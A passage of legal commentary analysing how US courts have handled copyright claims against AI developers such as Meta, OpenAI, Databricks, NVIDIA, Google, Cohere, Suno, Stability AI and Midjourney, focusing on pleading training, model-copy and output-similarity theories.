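Chhabria also dismissed the claims about copyright notices, partly because the authors alleged no facts showing that LLaMA had distributed their books. He gave them 21 days to amend everything except a negligence claim. They repleaded only the training claim, according to NYU's *Court Dismisses Most Claims in Authors' Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, and in 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on that claim because of fair use. Levi and colleagues thought the 2023 order "all but shuts the door" on some of the authors' theories. Because the authors did not replead those theories, Chhabria never had to decide whether better facts would have saved them.

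### Tremblay v. OpenAI and the book summaries

Kadrey, Silverman and Golden also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as did the novelist Paul Tremblay in a nearly identical complaint. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled on both complaints on 12 February 2024 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss* (2024). OpenAI, like Meta, had not moved to dismiss the direct infringement claim.

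The authors again argued that OpenAI was vicariously liable because every output was an infringing derivative work, and again cited *Range Road* to avoid showing similarity. Martínez-Olguín wrote that they "misunderstand" *Range Road*, for much the same reason Chhabria had given. Because they had not alleged that ChatGPT's outputs contained direct copies of their books, they had to show substantial similarity, and they had not alleged that any particular output was "substantially similar – or similar at all". She dismissed the vicarious claim with leave to amend, without reaching OpenAI's other objections that the authors had failed to allege that it could supervise the infringing conduct or benefited financially from it.

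The authors did ask ChatGPT to summarise their books, and they attached the results to their complaints, alleging that the summaries were accurate. Martínez-Olguín described the summaries in the background to her ruling but did not discuss them when she dismissed the vicarious claim, because the authors had based that claim on every output rather than on the summaries in particular.

The summaries may have been more useful as evidence of training, though even then they are modest evidence, because a model could learn the plot of a well-known novel from reviews. To sue over a summary, an author would have to identify the expression it takes. Themes and the bare outline of a plot are ideas, though a detailed retelling can take more than ideas. In *Tremblay* the summaries also weakened the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's training process removed authors' names by design. Martínez-Olguín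 observed that the summaries mentioned Tremblay and Silverman by name.

### Whether image generators are materially different

Runway cited *Kadrey* in its motion, and Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in footnote 16 of his August 2024 order why the artists' case was different. He described LLaMA as software designed to produce natural-sounding text and contrasted it with image generators "allegedly trained on, relying on, and perhaps able to invoke copyrighted images". He considered these products, and "the necessary allegations" about how developers train them and how they operate, "materially different".

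Orrick thus relied on both the products and the allegations without saying how much each mattered. The cases themselves allow a rough test.

Suing over an image generator was evidently not enough for the artists' claims about the finished Stable Diffusion model to survive. The same judge dismissed those claims in October 2023 and accepted them only after the artists added facts about what the model retained.

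Claims over text models have gone forward where plaintiffs pleaded outputs. In October 2025 Judge Eumi Lee, of the same court, declined to dismiss music publishers' complaint against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had trained a model on their song lyrics and that the model then gave the lyrics to users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). A judge in New York let authors proceed against OpenAI over its outputs, finding that a reasonable jury could consider the outputs substantially similar to the authors' works, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

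Researchers have extracted memorised works from both image and text models, so those experiments do not support Orrick's distinction either. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so it can reproduce a passage exactly, and anyone can check the match by reading. If the claim that a model contains copies fits one kind better, it is probably the text model.

Evidence is harder to collect before suing over a text model than over an image generator, but the legal test is the same. A generator prompted with Andersen's name draws something like her striped-shirted heroine, and she can put the picture in her complaint. A chatbot asked about Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* will usually describe the book. To find out whether the model retains the text, Kadrey would have to run an extraction test, which a commercial chatbot might block.

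The two judges also decided different questions. Chhabria rejected a claim about derivative works, while Orrick found a claim about copies plausible, so their legal conclusions are compatible.

Chhabria and Orrick seem to disagree about whose works the evidence must concern. Chhabria asked whether LLaMA recast any of the plaintiffs' own books. Orrick let the claim against DeviantArt proceed partly on research that had recovered other people's pictures. Under Orrick's approach, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs might have saved their model claim by citing general research on memorisation and adding a few suggestive outputs. Chhabria would probably have wanted evidence from their own books. One district judge's ruling does not bind another, so until the Ninth Circuit decides the question, a plaintiff's prospects may depend on which judge gets the case.

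### Databricks: copying that may not have reached the final model

A plaintiff using the training theory doesn't have to allege a similar output, but must allege facts about the developer's copying. Five authors ran into this requirement when they sued the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML (*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*).

Their original complaints, filed in March and May 2024, alleged that MosaicML had trained its MPT models on datasets containing their books. Databricks released a newer series of models, DBRX, also in March 2024, but the authors waited more than a year before asking to add a claim about it. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the addition in *Order Granting Leave to Amend* (2025), but warned that the allegations might prove "too conclusory". The authors had named particular datasets for MPT,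 but for DBRX they alleged little more than that the defendants had copied their works to train it, and cited some general statements by employees.

Breyer dismissed the DBRX claim that August. The authors had alleged that Databricks used open datasets drawn from pirate libraries, but only "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for facts they suspect but cannot confirm. Breyer wrote that such a belief still needs a factual foundation, and that the authors had no facts about what Databricks "actually used to train the DBRX models" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML's partial motion to dismiss copyright claims*, 2025). The claim over MPT continued (Bloomberg Law, *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model*, 2025).

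The MPT claim allowed the authors to try again on DBRX. A magistrate judge had already ruled that DBRX was relevant to the original complaints, so they could seek information about it in discovery, and Breyer had said they could ask to amend if discovery turned up supporting facts. They did, and on 21 April 2026 Breyer refused to dismiss the amended complaint (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2026).

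The public copy of the order redacts what Databricks allegedly did with the books. The visible parts show that the authors alleged Databricks had copied the books while developing DBRX, but not that the books were in the model's final training dataset. Databricks argued that this copying was too remote from the finished model to support a claim about DBRX, and the authors replied that the stage at which copying occurs doesn't matter.

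Breyer agreed with the authors because the new complaint tied the copying to DBRX. He wrote that measuring how close the tie was would require evidence, and that the defendants "may ultimately prevail on this issue". He also gave some weight to employee statements that he had found inadequate in 2025, because the authors could now present them alongside more direct ones.

The ruling shows that the training theory can apply even where the model theory may not. If the authors are right, Databricks infringed by making copies that may have left nothing in DBRX's weights. That could limit what the authors recover, because section 504 of the Copyright Act lets a plaintiff recover an infringer's profits only if they are attributable to the infringement, and DBRX's earnings are harder to attribute to books that did not train the final version. Databricks has since sought summary judgment. The cover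 of EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which supports the company, lists a hearing for 30 October 2026.

### NVIDIA: a named dataset and the customers' copies

Three of the same authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, sued the chipmaker NVIDIA over its NeMo Megatron language models. On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let their direct and contributory infringement claims proceed and dismissed the vicarious claim without prejudice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

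The authors suing NVIDIA alleged that it had trained a model called Megatron 345M on The Pile, a dataset that included a collection of about 196,640 books. NVIDIA said that it had used other parts of The Pile for that model and asked Tigar to accept information from a website as support. He declined, as Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* explains, because the contents of a document on a public website can still be disputed. NVIDIA may still be right, since a developer can easily leave out one part of a dataset, and discovery should show whether NVIDIA did.

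NVIDIA also objected to the complaint's references to unidentified models. Tigar refused to dismiss or strike them, but this was a limited victory for the authors, because they had said at the hearing that they were accusing only five named models and their checkpoints (versions saved during training), and NVIDIA accepted that scope. He also refused to remove references to BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, comparing the request to dismissing "allegations concerning paintbrushes in a case about a dolphin painting".

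The contributory claim concerned NVIDIA's customers. A company commits contributory infringement if it knowingly brings about or encourages infringement by someone else. The authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts that automatically downloaded The Pile and prepared it for training. In *Kadrey* and *Tremblay*, the users had only typed prompts, so they could have infringed only through the outputs. NVIDIA's customers, if the allegations are true, made complete copies of the books, so the authors could allege infringement by other people without relying on any generated text.

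Tigar found it plausible that NVIDIA knew about the infringement, because it had trained its own models on The Pile before helping customers get the same dataset. He also found that the authors had adequately alleged inducement. NVIDIA argued that they had to show advertising or promotion of infringing uses, but he answered that advertising is only one example of an inducing act.

The authors also succeeded in arguing that the scripts were a service tailored to infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* connects this argument to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which preserved liability for such services. Tigar accepted for now that the scripts served only to speed up infringement. That may be the weakest point in the claim, because the book collection is only one part of The Pile. If NVIDIA could train a model on the other parts, as it says it did,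 a customer could presumably use the scripts to do the same.

The vicarious claim failed for a different reason than in *Tremblay*. The authors had alleged infringement by others but had not shown that NVIDIA could stop it. NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but the authors alleged nothing to suggest it had the legal right or practical ability to prevent customers from obtaining The Pile elsewhere. Nor had they plausibly alleged that access to the dataset drew customers to NVIDIA.

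### Google: six models in, ten models out

The proposed class action against Google covers both text and image models. It combines a suit filed in July 2023 with one filed in April 2024 by visual artists led by the *Andersen* plaintiff Jingna Zhang. The *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024) listed works for each plaintiff and identified Google's models by name, but naming a model was not enough.

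On 11 September 2025 Judge Lee ruled on an amended complaint that covered sixteen models. She let the infringement claims proceed for PaLM, GLaM, LaMDA, Bard, Gemini and the image generator Imagen. She dismissed the claims about the other ten with prejudice, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee dismisses some infringement claims by visual creators on some models* (2025). Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025) quotes her observation that those ten appeared only once in the complaint, in a list of what seemed to be every generative model Google had developed. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any of their works were in the datasets used to train those ten.

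The ten included Codey, a coding model that Google built on a version of PaLM. The plaintiffs might have used Codey's connection to PaLM to support their claim, as the *Andersen* artists had used the connection between versions of Stable Diffusion, but they had alleged no facts about Codey.

Lee also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it had the practical ability to control Google's alleged infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) and the two other accounts describe a ruling about training data, and none reports a decision on whether a Google model is itself a copy. The case could eventually raise that question, since the Carlini team recovered training images from Google's Imagen.

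The wording of a complaint also limits what the plaintiffs can demand in discovery. In October 2025 the plaintiffs suing Google asked it for more datasets drawn from the web, arguing that "training" includes later refinement of a model and experiments that test how particular data affect its performance. Google replied that the case concerned only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from most of its data, and that, with one exception, it had trained none of the accused models on the requested datasets. The dispute resembles the one over DBRX, in which Breyer let a claim about copying during development go ahead. In September 2026 seven textbook authors asked to join the Google case and lead their own subclass, and both sides opposed the request, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026).

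### Works, a dataset and a named model

A training claim has to name a model, even though the infringing act is the copying of a book or picture, because outsiders rarely see a developer make the copy. They have to infer it by showing that their work is in a certain dataset and that the defendant used the dataset to develop a certain model. The claims about DBRX in 2025 and about Google's ten models failed because the plaintiffs could not, or did not, show that the defendant had used the dataset to develop those models.

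Courts are fairly flexible about how plaintiffs identify the copied works, as Orrick's rulings on the LAION datasets showed. Authors suing over Books3 have an easier task because they can search a known collection for their titles.

The dataset is the hardest part to plead. Meta's disclosure about Books3 gave Kadrey a claim that Meta did not try to dismiss. The plaintiffs in the Databricks case had no comparable disclosure about DBRX, and they saved their claim over that model only because their claim over MPT had already opened discovery. An author who merely suspects a secretive developer has no such route. As a side effect, the rule makes developers that publish less about their data harder to sue.

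A plaintiff who can observe the copying directly may need less of this. Two adult-film companies alleged that Meta used BitTorrent to download their films for AI training, and Judge Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). BitTorrent generally reveals the network addresses of the computers sharing a file, so a copyright owner can sometimes record a download as it happens, but must then connect the address to the company.

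## Authors v. OpenAI and Advance Local v. Cohere: what counts as a similar output

Judge Orrick doubted in 2023 that the *Andersen* artists could sue over a generator's outputs without alleging something like substantial similarity. Two of his colleagues in Northern California then dismissed authors' output claims because the authors had not identified any infringing text. Plaintiffs in New York identified particular chatbot answers, and in autumn 2025 two federal judges in Manhattan, Sidney Stein and Colleen McMahon, let claims over those answers go forward. Both were ruling on motions to dismiss, so neither decided whether any answer infringes.

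### Two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels

Stein is handling about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI that the federal courts combined in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). One group of plaintiffs, authors including Martin, John Grisham and Jodi Picoult, wants to represent a class. They alleged that OpenAI trained its models on their books and that ChatGPT infringes when it summarises the books or outlines sequels. OpenAI moved to dismiss the claim about outputs.

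OpenAI first objected that the judge had nothing to compare because the complaint did not contain "a single quoted sentence or phrase from any ChatGPT output", according to MediaPost's *Book Authors Can Proceed With Copyright Claims Against OpenAI*. The plaintiffs responded by filing outputs with their brief opposing the motion to dismiss. A judge deciding such a motion normally looks only at the complaint, but may also read documents on which the complaint relies. Stein considered the outputs on that basis, Loeb & Loeb explains. So a plaintiff can describe an output in the complaint and produce it later, though attaching it from the start is safer.

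Submitting the outputs can also get a claim dismissed. In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, a judge who has both the original work and the output may compare them at the pleading stage and dismiss the claim if no reasonable jury could find them substantially similar.

In his ruling of 27 October 2025, Stein found that the authors had adequately alleged that OpenAI copied their books, leaving only the question of similarity. He applied the Second Circuit's "more discerning observer" test, which courts use for works that mix protected and unprotected material. The observer sets aside the unprotected elements and asks whether what remains is substantially similar. This resembles the filtering step in the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic test, but a New York plaintiff does not have to pass two separate tests. Stein added in a footnote that he would have reached the same result under the simpler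 "ordinary observer" test, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025).

The first output he examined was a detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He acknowledged that it left out many of the plot twists and much of the character development, but thought it was an attempted "abridgment or condensation" of central copyrightable elements such as setting, plot and characters. Both terms come from the statutory definition of a derivative work. Publishers Weekly's *Authors' Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes him as writing that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes".

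The judge's list of plot, characters and themes is broader than the test he was applying allows. Themes are ideas, so a more discerning observer should set them aside. Plot and characters can support the finding on their own if the summary retells them in enough detail.

The second output was an outline for an alternative sequel to one of Martin's books. Similarity of plot matters less here because the outline was meant to invent new events. It could still take Martin's characters and their world, which is why copyright gives authors control over sequels. Andersen made a closely similar complaint about pictures of her striped-shirted heroine in new situations. Reusing only the characters' names would not make the outline similar enough to infringe.

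Stein discussed only those two examples. He wrote that the other outputs were mostly "significantly less detailed" and that he did not need to go through them, because the authors had alleged "some outputs" that a reasonable jury could find substantially similar (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) reproduces the passage). Two outputs about one novelist's books were therefore enough for the proposed class's output claim to survive the motion to dismiss. Whether ChatGPT's outputs about Grisham's thrillers are also substantially similar was left for later.

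He also left fair use for later, writing that he did not mean to "suggest a view" on it. The law firm Saul Ewing quotes this statement in *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*, but the memo also says he found the outputs substantially similar to the books. He found only that a jury could reach that conclusion.

### How much of a novel a summary may take

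OpenAI had argued that summarising a book does not necessarily infringe. Its example was "The butler did it", an accurate summary of the last chapter of Mary Roberts Rinehart's *The Door*. That sentence plainly does not infringe, and Stein's ruling does not imply otherwise. It is harder to say at what point between that sentence and a full retelling a summary begins to infringe.

In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, the law professor Matthew Sag reads Stein's opinion as suggesting that short summaries of popular fiction very likely infringe unless they qualify as fair use. He calls this a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between ideas and expression, and warns that it endangers thousands of Wikipedia articles.

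This goes further than the ruling, since Stein wrote about what a jury could find and stressed how detailed the first summary was. But Sag has a point, because Stein did not explain what would make a summary brief or general enough to be safe, and he let the claim continue without deciding whether the less detailed outputs were similar. A Wikipedia editor would learn little from the opinion about how long a plot section may be. The editor would probably have a stronger fair use defence than OpenAI but would still have to rely on it, though most people assume plot summaries need no defence.

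OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, describes the summaries as short factual recitations of plot and characters, no different from those on Wikipedia and Goodreads. It also says that Martin's own website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. The links are useful mainly as evidence against market harm, because a reader who wants a free summary already has several. They do not show that ChatGPT's summaries are lawful, because tolerating one summary does not license another.

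### Cohere and summaries of the news

A summary of a novel repeats events the novelist invented, but anyone may copy the facts in a news story. Stein contrasted the summary of Martin's novel with summaries of news.

McMahon considered the question in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian, had sued the Canadian company Cohere in February 2025 over its Command models. They attached 75 sample outputs to their complaint. Fifty reproduced text verbatim, and the other 25 were summaries or mixed summary with copied text. The publishers called the summaries "substitutive", meaning that a user who reads one doesn't need to visit the publisher's site.

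Cohere moved to dismiss the claims based on the theory that summaries infringe, along with the secondary liability and trademark claims. It did not challenge the claims about training or about fetching web pages to answer users' questions in real time, according to *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss* by the News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade association. McMahon denied the motion in full on 13 November 2025.

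Cohere argued that many of the summaries copied nothing protected, because Command "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences", and that any copying in the rest was minimal. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) quotes the passage. The underlying principle is sound. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that no one can own facts, however much work went into gathering them. News organisations rely on this rule when they report a rival's scoop in their own words.

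Suppose a newspaper reveals that a county engineer ignored three warnings about a bridge before it collapsed. Anyone may repeat the warnings, their dates and the collapse, even if the reporter spent a year uncovering them. But the reporter also chose to open with a school bus driver who crossed the bridge every morning, to hold back the third warning until the end, and to compare the rusted beams to wet cardboard. If a chatbot paraphrases each paragraph in the same order and keeps the cardboard comparison, it copies the reporter's choices along with the facts, even though its wording is different.

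In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the Second Circuit applied the same idea to abstracts written by people. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The court held that most of the abstracts at issue infringed because, even in another language, they closely followed the original articles' structure and phrasing.

McMahon held that the publishers had adequately alleged that Command's outputs were "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). The law firm Miller Johnson (*Déjà Sue*, 2025) considers it a factual issue whether particular summaries infringe. Cohere can therefore raise its argument again later, one summary at a time. It may well win on some of them, because a two-line answer that gives the date of a court hearing contains almost nothing a reporter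 created.

A summary that copies only facts does not infringe, even if it completely satisfies a reader, so the publishers' word "substitutive" can mislead here. Substitution matters to fair use, but that question arises only after the plaintiff has shown that the summary copied protected expression.

The 75 examples in *Cohere* are also much better evidence for the output theory than for the model theory. If Command fetched an article just before answering, the similarity may come entirely from the fetched page, and the weights may retain nothing of the article. Similarly, ChatGPT could have learned the plot of *A Game of Thrones* from reviews, as in *Tremblay*. The authors can compare the summary with the novel without showing where ChatGPT got the plot, but they would need to show this to argue that OpenAI's models contain the novel.

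### When the plaintiffs wrote the prompts

Plaintiffs usually collect outputs by typing prompts themselves, and defendants object that this proves nothing about ordinary users. Stein addressed the objection in *Opinion & Order* (2025), issued on 15 December in a suit by Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET, IGN and other online publications. OpenAI argued that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had caused ChatGPT to copy its articles. Stein answered that because Ziff Davis had obtained copies, it was plausible that other people had too. At this stage, he wrote, it was enough that the allegations established ChatGPT's "capacity" to generate such outputs.

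Stein made this point about a claim that OpenAI had distributed copies without their copyright management information, such as authors' names. OpenAI had not moved to dismiss the separate claim that the outputs infringed, but the same reasoning applies to it. The reasoning also avoids the question of consent, since a copyright owner who asks a chatbot for a copy of its own article has arguably consented to that copy. Stein treated the lawyers' copies as evidence of what ChatGPT gave other people, not as the violation itself.

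The claim also required distribution, and OpenAI argued that showing text on a screen is only a public display. Stein rejected that argument at this stage, partly because OpenAI's terms of use allegedly transfer ownership of an output to the user. He also found that the publisher had alleged complete copies of its articles, some in ChatGPT outputs and some in a sample of training data that OpenAI had published. A plaintiff bringing this claim must therefore allege more than Martin did, because the summary in his case did not need to match his text.

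Stein had drawn a similar inference in April 2025 about infringement by ChatGPT's users, in the *New York Times*'s case. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported that he found it plausible that third parties had infringed, given the newspapers' many examples and "widely publicized" instances of infringement by users. He relied on that ruling to let Ziff Davis pursue contributory infringement as well, and held that OpenAI did not need to know of specific infringements. Both rulings came before the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, so their reasoning on contributory liability may need revisiting.

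Evidence about actual users now exists, and it favours OpenAI on verbatim copying. According to OpenAI's September 2026 motion, its expert searched 95 million outputs from 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the authors' books and found 14 instances of verbatim or near-verbatim copying:

14 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00007%

Twelve of the 14 had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122. The authors' side examined a larger sample, which partly overlapped with OpenAI's, and found 31 instances in 108 million conversations, an even lower rate.

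The authors' expert also tried to force the models to reproduce the books. He sent more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which contained a passage and an instruction to continue it word for word. Of these attempts, 0.53% worked. The longest continuous passage reproduced was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the book. OpenAI says that no ordinary user would do this and that the techniques do not work in ChatGPT itself.

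These numbers come from a party's brief and count only verbatim matches, a narrower category than Stein considered in his October ruling. A plot summary in new words would not be counted, so neither of the two outputs he relied on would qualify unless it also quoted the book. The numbers don't measure how often users ask for summaries.

The strength of the objection also depends on the prompt. It is strong when an expert pastes in part of a page and asks for the rest, because the plaintiff has supplied much of the expression and chosen an unusual task. An ordinary request that any student might make, such as one for a detailed summary of a bestseller, leaves the objection weak. The music companies' own investigator was also the only witness in *Range Road*, but the restaurant had chosen the songs.

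Stein may not decide the output claim soon, because the September motions are mainly about other issues. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) seeks judgment on downloading, training and the distribution of books, but not on infringement by ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI wants a ruling that training was fair use, and says in a footnote that any claim about a particular output would need "a separate and individualized analysis". That is probably right, and it will make the claim hard to try on behalf of a class. Two outputs were enough to get the claim past a motion to dismiss, but at trial each author will presumably need outputs that resemble their own books.

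### Why recorded music is different

With books and news, a plaintiff gains by finding a closer match. With recorded music, even a perfect imitation may not be enough.

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and lyrics, and often belongs to a music publisher. The other covers the sound recording, meaning a particular recorded performance, and often belongs to a record label. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act limits the sound recording copyright. Its owner can stop others from duplicating the recording's actual sounds or making a derivative work that remixes or alters them, but cannot stop someone from recording other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A tribute band that imitates every detail of a famous record does not infringe the copyright in the recording, though it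 still needs permission for the song.

Now suppose that a user asks a music generator for a soul ballad and gets one with the voice, drum sound and arrangement of a well-known record. If the generator synthesised those sounds rather than reusing the recording, section 114(b) gives the generator's owner a strong defence against the label, and the closeness of the match does not weaken it. If the ballad also copies the melody or the words, the songwriter can sue over the composition in the ordinary way. (In Germany, GEMA, a society that represents songwriters and composers, has sued the generator Suno over compositions.)

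Suno has moved to dismiss claims over its outputs, and whether section 114(b) defeats such claims still appears to be unsettled. A judge refused to dismiss a class action against Suno by musicians including Jason Isbell, which The Chicks and 15 others have since joined. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) describes that suit as concerning unauthorised voiceprints and likenesses. A singer's right in their own voice comes from a different body of law, so the refusal does not show that a soundalike infringes a recording.

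The record labels' case against Suno, filed in June 2024, is awaiting a summary judgment ruling on fair use. In October 2026 Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit, which covers more than 60,000 additional recordings, until that ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Section 114(b) does not protect Suno from the claim that it infringed by copying recordings for training, because a developer that downloads a recording duplicates its actual sounds. Soundalike outputs can still help the labels prove that Suno copied their recordings, much as images generated from prompts using McKernan's name helped the *Andersen* artists.

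Section 114(b) is harder to apply if a model has memorised a recording and generates it again from its weights. The label could argue that the output recaptures the original sounds "indirectly", a word the section uses, and that playing an MP3 also rebuilds sound from numbers. The developer would reply that the model had synthesised new sounds, however similar they are. The answer would depend on whether the weights hold the recording or only enough general information to imitate it. The *Andersen* parties are disputing the same question about pictures.

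## Getty v. Stability AI and Disney v. Midjourney: complaints built on matching images

The *Andersen* artists have had trouble producing generated pictures that closely match their own. Owners of very familiar images can do this more easily, and several have sued the same defendants. Getty Images, a stock photography company, sued Stability over pictures that carry a garbled version of its watermark. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney over pictures of their characters. In July 2026 EVOX Productions, which photographs cars for dealers and car websites, filed two suits that together name all four *Andersen* defendants.

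### Getty's watermark

Getty first sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023, a few weeks after the artists filed. It dropped that case in August 2025 and sued again in Northern California, where Stability had accepted the courts' jurisdiction. Getty alleged that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on more than 12 million Getty photographs, and set one beside a generated picture with an altered Getty watermark, according to Knowing Machines' *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It pleaded copyright infringement and six other claims, mostly about the watermark.

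Stability moved to dismiss those six claims but not the copyright claim. Judge Trina Thompson's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued on 23 April, therefore did not rule on how to plead training or outputs, and it does not cite *Andersen*. Thompson recounted allegations about both training and outputs but did not mention any allegation that the model is itself a copy. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that she had found the copyright claim sufficient, but Stability had not asked her to consider it.

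Judge Thompson dismissed the claim about copyright management information. Getty argued that its watermark on a picture it did not make gives false information about the picture's source. Under Section 1202(a), the defendant must know that the information is false and must provide it with the intent to induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Thompson found that Getty had adequately alleged the knowledge but not the intent. Getty appeared to concede in its complaint that the watermarks were "incidental byproducts" of overfitting or memorisation during training. Thompson contrasted this with *Splunk v. Cribl* (2023), in which the defendant had allegedly copied code and put its own copyright notice on it to hide the copying. She gave Getty until 7 May to amend.

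The allegation that hurt Getty on this claim could help it on the copyright claim, because a model that draws Getty's watermark has retained something specific from Getty's pictures, though it may be only the mark. A watermark that appears on millions of photographs is repeated far more often in training than any one photograph, and the Carlini team found no Getty pictures among those it recovered. The watermark is strong evidence that Stability trained on Getty's images but weak evidence that the weights contain any one of them.

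Getty did better under trademark law. Thompson let those claims proceed because a distorted Getty mark on a generated picture might confuse people about where the picture came from. Stability argued that they were really copyright claims recast as trademark claims, which the Supreme Court had barred in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Thompson disagreed, because Getty objected to its mark appearing on Stability's pictures, not to Stability passing off Getty's photographs as its own. Few artists could bring the same claim. Getty owns eight registered trademarks, whereas the *Andersen* artists have to argue that the look of their work identifies its source.

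Judge Thompson will hear motions for summary judgment in July 2027 and has set a jury trial for January 2028, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Getty has also sued Stability in England.

### Why a character is easier to match than a style

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) called the generator a "virtual vending machine" and reproduced its images as evidence. A user who asks for Darth Vader or the Minions in a particular setting gets high-quality pictures of those characters. Other exhibits, described in Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, show Yoda, Iron Man, Elsa and Bart Simpson beside close recreations. Warner Bros. and DC Comics filed a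 similar suit that September, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, and Judge John Kronstadt combined the two cases in November.

The studios listed registered works and alleged that the registrations cover the characters in them, rather than relying on Midjourney's pictures matching particular frames of their films. The Ninth Circuit has long accepted that copyright can protect a character apart from any one story. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case against a man who sold replica Batmobiles, it held that the Batmobile was such a character. The court required that a character have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive.

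Suppose a user asks Midjourney for a picture of Yoda ironing a shirt. No film contains that scene, so no frame would match the output. But the output reproduces Yoda's ears, wrinkled green face and robe, which are the film-makers' expression. The court can compare the character in the output with the character in the registered films, and the new setting hardly matters.

A court has much less to compare when a claim rests on an artist's style. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to ideas, methods and concepts, and a style is largely a way of making pictures that an artist can apply to any subject. The Casper study that the *Andersen* artists cited shows that Stable Diffusion learned to imitate named artists, but it does not show that any picture copied protected expression. If a user asks for a lighthouse in the manner of a painter who never painted one, the court may have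 no particular painting to compare with the result.

Copyright does not protect every character. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the creator of the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each represented an emotion, claimed that Disney had copied them in the film *Inside Out*. The Ninth Circuit affirmed dismissal of her complaint, partly because nobody can own the idea of pairing colours with emotions and partly because the Moodsters' appearance had changed a good deal over time. Sarah Andersen's pictures of her dark-haired heroine in a striped shirt are the part of the *Andersen* complaint's pictorial evidence most similar to the studios' evidence. Andersen has drawn that character consistently for years, though the character is much simpler than Darth Vader.

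Even with famous characters, the studios may have to litigate each output separately, because every picture differs and the fair use analysis may differ too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in the article, compares an output to an unfinished painting that the user may still alter. That argument seems weak on reproduction, since a saved picture of Yoda is already a copy whatever the user does with it next, but it may be stronger on fair use. Midjourney has answered that its generator does not regurgitate training material, which is a better reply to a claim about copied frames than to one about copied characters.

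For the output claim, the studios also don't have to prove what Midjourney's weights contain. A model can learn to draw Yoda from thousands of stills, posters and fan drawings without memorising any of them.

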